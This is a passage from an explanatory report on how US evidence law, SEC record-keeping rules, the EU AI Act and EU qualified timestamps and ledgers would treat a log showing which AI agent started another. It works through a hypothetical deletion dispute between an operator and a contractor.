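As in the Horizon cases, a bug or an administrator could have made the line wrong before the store sealed it. To show that this happened, the contractor would need the harness's fault reports, the exact version of its code, the complete log entries and a record of what administrators did during the run. An operator could make that last record more useful by giving administrators' entries an identity that no agent can use, and by sending the record to storage that administrators do not control.

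The Court of Appeal's question about independent evidence also applies to agent logs. If a log line is the only evidence that C started D, the operator has shown only that its harness wrote the line. The model provider's copy of the request that led to D could settle whether C did start D, as the bank's record settled the question for Burke.

None of this would help if the operator could decide after the accident what to hand over. Sub-postmasters depended on the Post Office to request the audit data and on Fujitsu to extract it. A contract that gave each party, or its expert, direct access to the store and the fault reports would remove that dependence. The parties would need to agree to it before their agents began work, when neither yet knew whom the record would incriminate.

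## Rules of evidence and record-keeping law for machine logs

Suppose the operator sues the contractor who wrote agent C's instructions in an American federal court. The operator's main exhibit is the log whose third line reads "C started D". The judge decides whether the jury may see the log (admissibility). If the judge admits it, the jury decides how far to believe it (weight). Most of the protections engineers have designed for logs affect weight, and a judge can admit a log that has none of them.

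### Authenticating the log

A party who offers an exhibit must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the operator needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is the harness's log from the day of the deletion. An English court would presume that the harness was working unless there was evidence to the contrary, whereas a federal court expects the operator to offer some evidence that it was.

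One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could testify that the harness writes a line whenever it starts an agent, that it takes the parent's name from the conversation the request came from, and that the lines were right whenever staff checked them. The rule doesn't require a hash chain, a seal or an outside copy. This testimony would probably be enough even if the log was a plain file that D could edit.

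For text messages, *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2020) lists other methods of authentication: testimony from someone with personal knowledge, comparison with other authenticated messages, circumstantial evidence, and production in discovery, the stage before trial when each side hands over relevant documents. Discovery could help the contractor, because if the operator hands over a fuller log that lists B as the parent, it can hardly deny later that the log is its own.

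Critics say the text of Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the evidence rules warned that repealing the rule could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence". A harness's log would probably be such evidence.

### What a certificate must contain

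Since 1 December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a party authenticate machine-generated records with a written certificate instead of an engineer's live testimony. According to Proskauer, the committee's examples of suitable records include an operating system's automated log of the USB devices connected to a computer. A kernel's log of process starts is a similar kind of record.

The certifier cannot simply declare the log accurate. Joseph, in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, explains that the certificate must set out the certifier's qualifications, the testimony the certifier would give at trial, and the process that produced the evidence. For the spawn log, a thorough certificate would cover:

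1. the certifier's job and experience with the harness;
2. the version of the harness that ran that day, and how it chose which agent to name as the parent;
3. the starts it does not record, such as agents launched from a command line;
4. where each line went after the harness wrote it, and who could change it there;
5. how the certifier exported the log, and which fields the export left out.

Points 3 and 4 would help the contractor most, but a lawyer for the operator might leave them out. The rule calls for a system that produces an accurate result, and an engineer can honestly certify accuracy for the starts the harness does record.

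Rule 902(14) covers copies. The certifier typically hashes the original file and the copy, and certifies that the hashes match. This proves that the exhibit is the same as the file that was on the operator's disk on the day of copying. If staff had changed "B started D" to "C started D" the week before, both files would contain the change, so the hashes would still match and the certificate would be correct.

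The certifier must be qualified but need not be independent, so the operator can use its own employee. The witness on the Horizon audit data was similarly an employee of Fujitsu, which ran the system.

The operator must give the contractor written notice and hand over the log and the certificate before using them. The contractor can object that the notice left no time for an expert to examine the harness, that the certificate is too vague, or that the harness was not accurate. In a criminal case, the defendant might also invoke the constitutional right to confront witnesses if the prosecutor showed the certificate to the jury.

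A valid certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to these rules, notes that the other side can still argue that certified computer output is unreliable.

### Hearsay, and who wrote each line

The hearsay rule generally excludes a statement made outside court when a party offers it as proof that the statement is true. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so the hearsay rule does not cover most machine records.

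The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court applied this definition in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested the defendant near the Mexican border, and he said he was still in Mexico at the time. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker north of the border, labelled with coordinates that matched an agent's GPS reading. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand and typed the label. The court acknowledged that a machine can malfunction or be tampered with, but treated those as authentication problems, and the defendant had not raised an authentication objection.

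On this reasoning, a line that the harness wrote by itself is not hearsay, but a line that an administrator typed or a supervisor's note approving the deletion is. To use such entries, the operator would normally rely on Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. The operator would have to show that someone with knowledge made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event, and that making such entries was a regular practice of the business. An entry that an administrator added after the accident to "correct" D's parent would be hard to fit within this exception.

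The judge must find it more likely than not that these conditions hold, a stricter test than the one for authenticity. Even then, the contractor can keep the entry out by showing that the way the operator prepared it makes it untrustworthy. Poor protection can therefore affect admissibility here. If every engineer shared one administrator account, for example, the contractor could argue that nobody knows who made the entry. The contractor can more easily use the same entries against the operator, because a company generally cannot raise a hearsay objection to what its own employees wrote about their work.

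Agents' own statements are harder to classify. Suppose D's output includes the sentence "C started me". The definition of hearsay does not seem to cover it, because a language model is not a person. But unlike a marker that software places on a map, the sentence may be wrong because D misread its context or because C planted the claim there. The committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. Hearsay is usually remedied by cross-examining the speaker, which is impossible with an AI process.

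Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, disagrees about the remedy. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he writes that American evidence rules can handle most AI evidence but have a gap where ordinary witnesses repeat what an AI system told them. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin proposes closing this gap with hearsay law. If courts agreed, the operator could not simply read D's sentence to the jury as proof that C started D.

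### Proposed Rule 707

Expert testimony has to pass a stricter test under Rule 702. The party who calls the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works.

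The committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. The draft open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026 would require "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a party offers it without an expert and it would fall under Rule 702 as witness testimony. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, a national bar association, feared that courts would apply the stricter test to location data and surveillance footage, which they now routinely admit. Other critics warned that parties with little money could not afford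 the experts the rule would require.

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft. In a later letter, it argued that existing rules were enough and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Some commentators thought it was too early for any rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

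The committee's May 2026 redraft of the rule covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence". It takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The party offering the evidence must give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

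The committee did not send the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. On 15 October the committee heard from experts in Boston, who struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

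### Whether the rule would reach a spawn log

Both versions apply only to evidence that would need an expert if a person gave it. Someone who watched C start D could say so as an ordinary witness, so a line the harness wrote at that moment is probably outside the rule. Inferring from similar wording that C must have started D takes a method, and a party presenting that conclusion through a person would normally need an expert. The table applies this distinction to five kinds of evidence. Rule 707 is not in force, and no court has ruled on any of them under it.

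| Evidence that C started D | Hearsay? | Rule 707 as first published | Rule 707 as redrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line the harness wrote when D started | No | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| A line an administrator typed later | Yes | Outside | Outside |
| D's own statement that C started it | Probably not | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| A link that a program inferred with fixed rules | Probably not | Covered | Unclear |
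| A link that a language model inferred | Probably not | Covered | Covered |

D's own statement is the weakest evidence in the table, but it may fall outside both the hearsay rule and Rule 707. Rule 707's comparison with expert testimony does not help exclude it, because a person who said "C hired me" would be an ordinary witness. The contractor could still ask the judge to exclude the statement under Rule 403 as more misleading than useful.

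The fourth row shows a gap the committee created by narrowing the rule. A program that matches agents by comparing their text according to fixed rules can name the wrong parent as easily as a language model can, but it may not count as artificial intelligence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions". For a spawn log, that wording would work better than either draft because it would separate links the harness recorded from links that software of any kind inferred afterwards.

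Rule 707 would matter more for an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, where AI agents read the transcripts and classified the attackers' motives. A party offering those classifications without calling an investigator to testify would have to show that the method was reliable. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether the process has worked in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it, which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

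The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. If the contractor produced enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the operator had used generative AI to fabricate the log, the operator would have to prove that the log was more likely than not authentic. A digest that did not match the log could be part of that evidence. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the ordinary low standard would still apply if an administrator had typed C in place of B. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents had encountered a deepfake challenge, and the committee does not think the rule is needed yet.

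### The SEC's two ways to keep a record

Rules of evidence apply once there is a dispute, but some regulators also prescribe how firms must keep records beforehand. One of the strictest examples is Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to the records that securities brokers must preserve. It would apply to a log of AI agents only if the log formed part of such a record.

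Until 2023, a broker that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC (2022) then added an alternative. FINRA (2022), which supervises most American brokers, explains that brokers may now use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must allow someone to recreate the original record.

Suppose a broker's log contains the line "B started D" and an administrator tries to change it to "C started D". With unalterable storage, the original line stays and the administrator can only add another. With an audit trail, the administrator may be able to change the line, but the system must keep the old version, the time of the change and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made it. Either way, an examiner can find both versions if the system works as the rule requires.

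However, the broker runs that system, and its staff could configure the storage. The rule does not require attestation or a hash that an outsider holds. The amendments also ended the duty to notify the supervising body before using an electronic system. Brokers must still name someone who undertakes to give regulators the records, but that person may now be an executive of the firm instead of an outside party.

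### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets more specific requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results.

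Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, so the model provider's copy of B's request may fall under a different company's duty, or under none if its model is not part of a high-risk system.

The three articles do not mention which agent started which. An agent's start is arguably an event relevant to risk, especially if the agent can delete data, but the text leaves that to providers and technical standards. The articles also do not require tamper evidence, attestation or an independent keeper. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses. This covers intruders but not the operator's own administrators, who are authorised.

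These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported that month. Until those dates, a provider can comply with the AI Act without keeping such a log.

### Timestamps and ledgers that courts must presume accurate

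A separate EU law gives certain records an advantage in court. A 2014 regulation created the qualified timestamp, and Regulation 2024/1183 added the qualified electronic ledger. "Qualified" means that a national supervisory body has approved the service's provider and that independent assessors audit the provider at least every two years.

A qualified timestamp must bind a time to data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes. Courts in the EU then presume that the time is accurate and the data is intact. If the operator obtained such a timestamp at 14:04 for 767, the root of the eight-record log, the contractor would have to prove that the time was wrong or that someone had altered the root. The presumption does not cover whether the records under the root are true, so an operator who had timestamped both "B started D" and "C started D" would hold two timestamps with equal legal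 force.

A qualified ledger suits a spawn log better. Its provider must establish where each entry came from, put the entries in a unique chronological order, and record them so that any later change is immediately detectable. Courts then presume that the order is accurate and the entries are intact. If the operator registered both versions, the ledger would contain both in the order the operator submitted them.

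Agent Flight Recorder's roots on a public blockchain would not get this presumption, because no approved provider runs the blockchain. Under Article 45k, a court may not reject an electronic ledger merely because it is electronic or unqualified, so the roots could still be used as evidence, but the operator would have to explain why the court should trust them.

The following table compares what the laws require.

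| Law | Tamper evidence | Attestation | Keeper independent of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | Yes, by unalterable storage or an audit trail | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | No | No | No |
| Qualified timestamp | Yes, for the stamped data | No | Usually |
| Qualified electronic ledger | Yes, for the entries | No | Usually |

The last two rows contain "usually" because the regulation requires an approved provider but does not expressly forbid a company from gaining approval and serving itself. Cheating this way would be expensive because the company would have to pass the audits. A more practical weakness is that nobody has to use either service, so an operator that expects its log to be embarrassing can leave it unstamped and still offer it in court.

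### An unprotected log in front of a jury

American courts have accepted for decades that computer records can be altered. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a case about fraudulent cash-machine withdrawals, the Ninth Circuit held that the mere possibility of alteration did not make the bank's records untrustworthy. The opposite rule would keep out nearly every business record, because an administrator can change almost any of them. For the contractor, the holding means that pointing to the operator's root access will probably not keep the log from the jury.

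The same fact can still persuade the jury to discount the log. The contractor may present evidence of who had access, which faults the harness had and whether any outsider held a copy. If the operator had published a root every minute and the log matched those roots, the jury would have good reason to believe that nobody had edited line 3 after that. The contractor could then argue only that the harness had recorded the wrong parent at the start.

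Juries may also trust a protected log too much. An expert's testimony that every signature is valid can lead jurors to believe that every entry is true. The note to draft Rule 707 recommends that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". Judges could give the same warning about a signed spawn log without waiting for the rule.

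If the operator deletes the log, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. A party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails to do so and the records cannot be replaced, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

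A seal or a numbered log can help the contractor prove that records are missing. Without either, the contractor may have no evidence to show the judge. Even with one, the contractor will struggle to prove intent if an overloaded recorder could equally have caused the gap.
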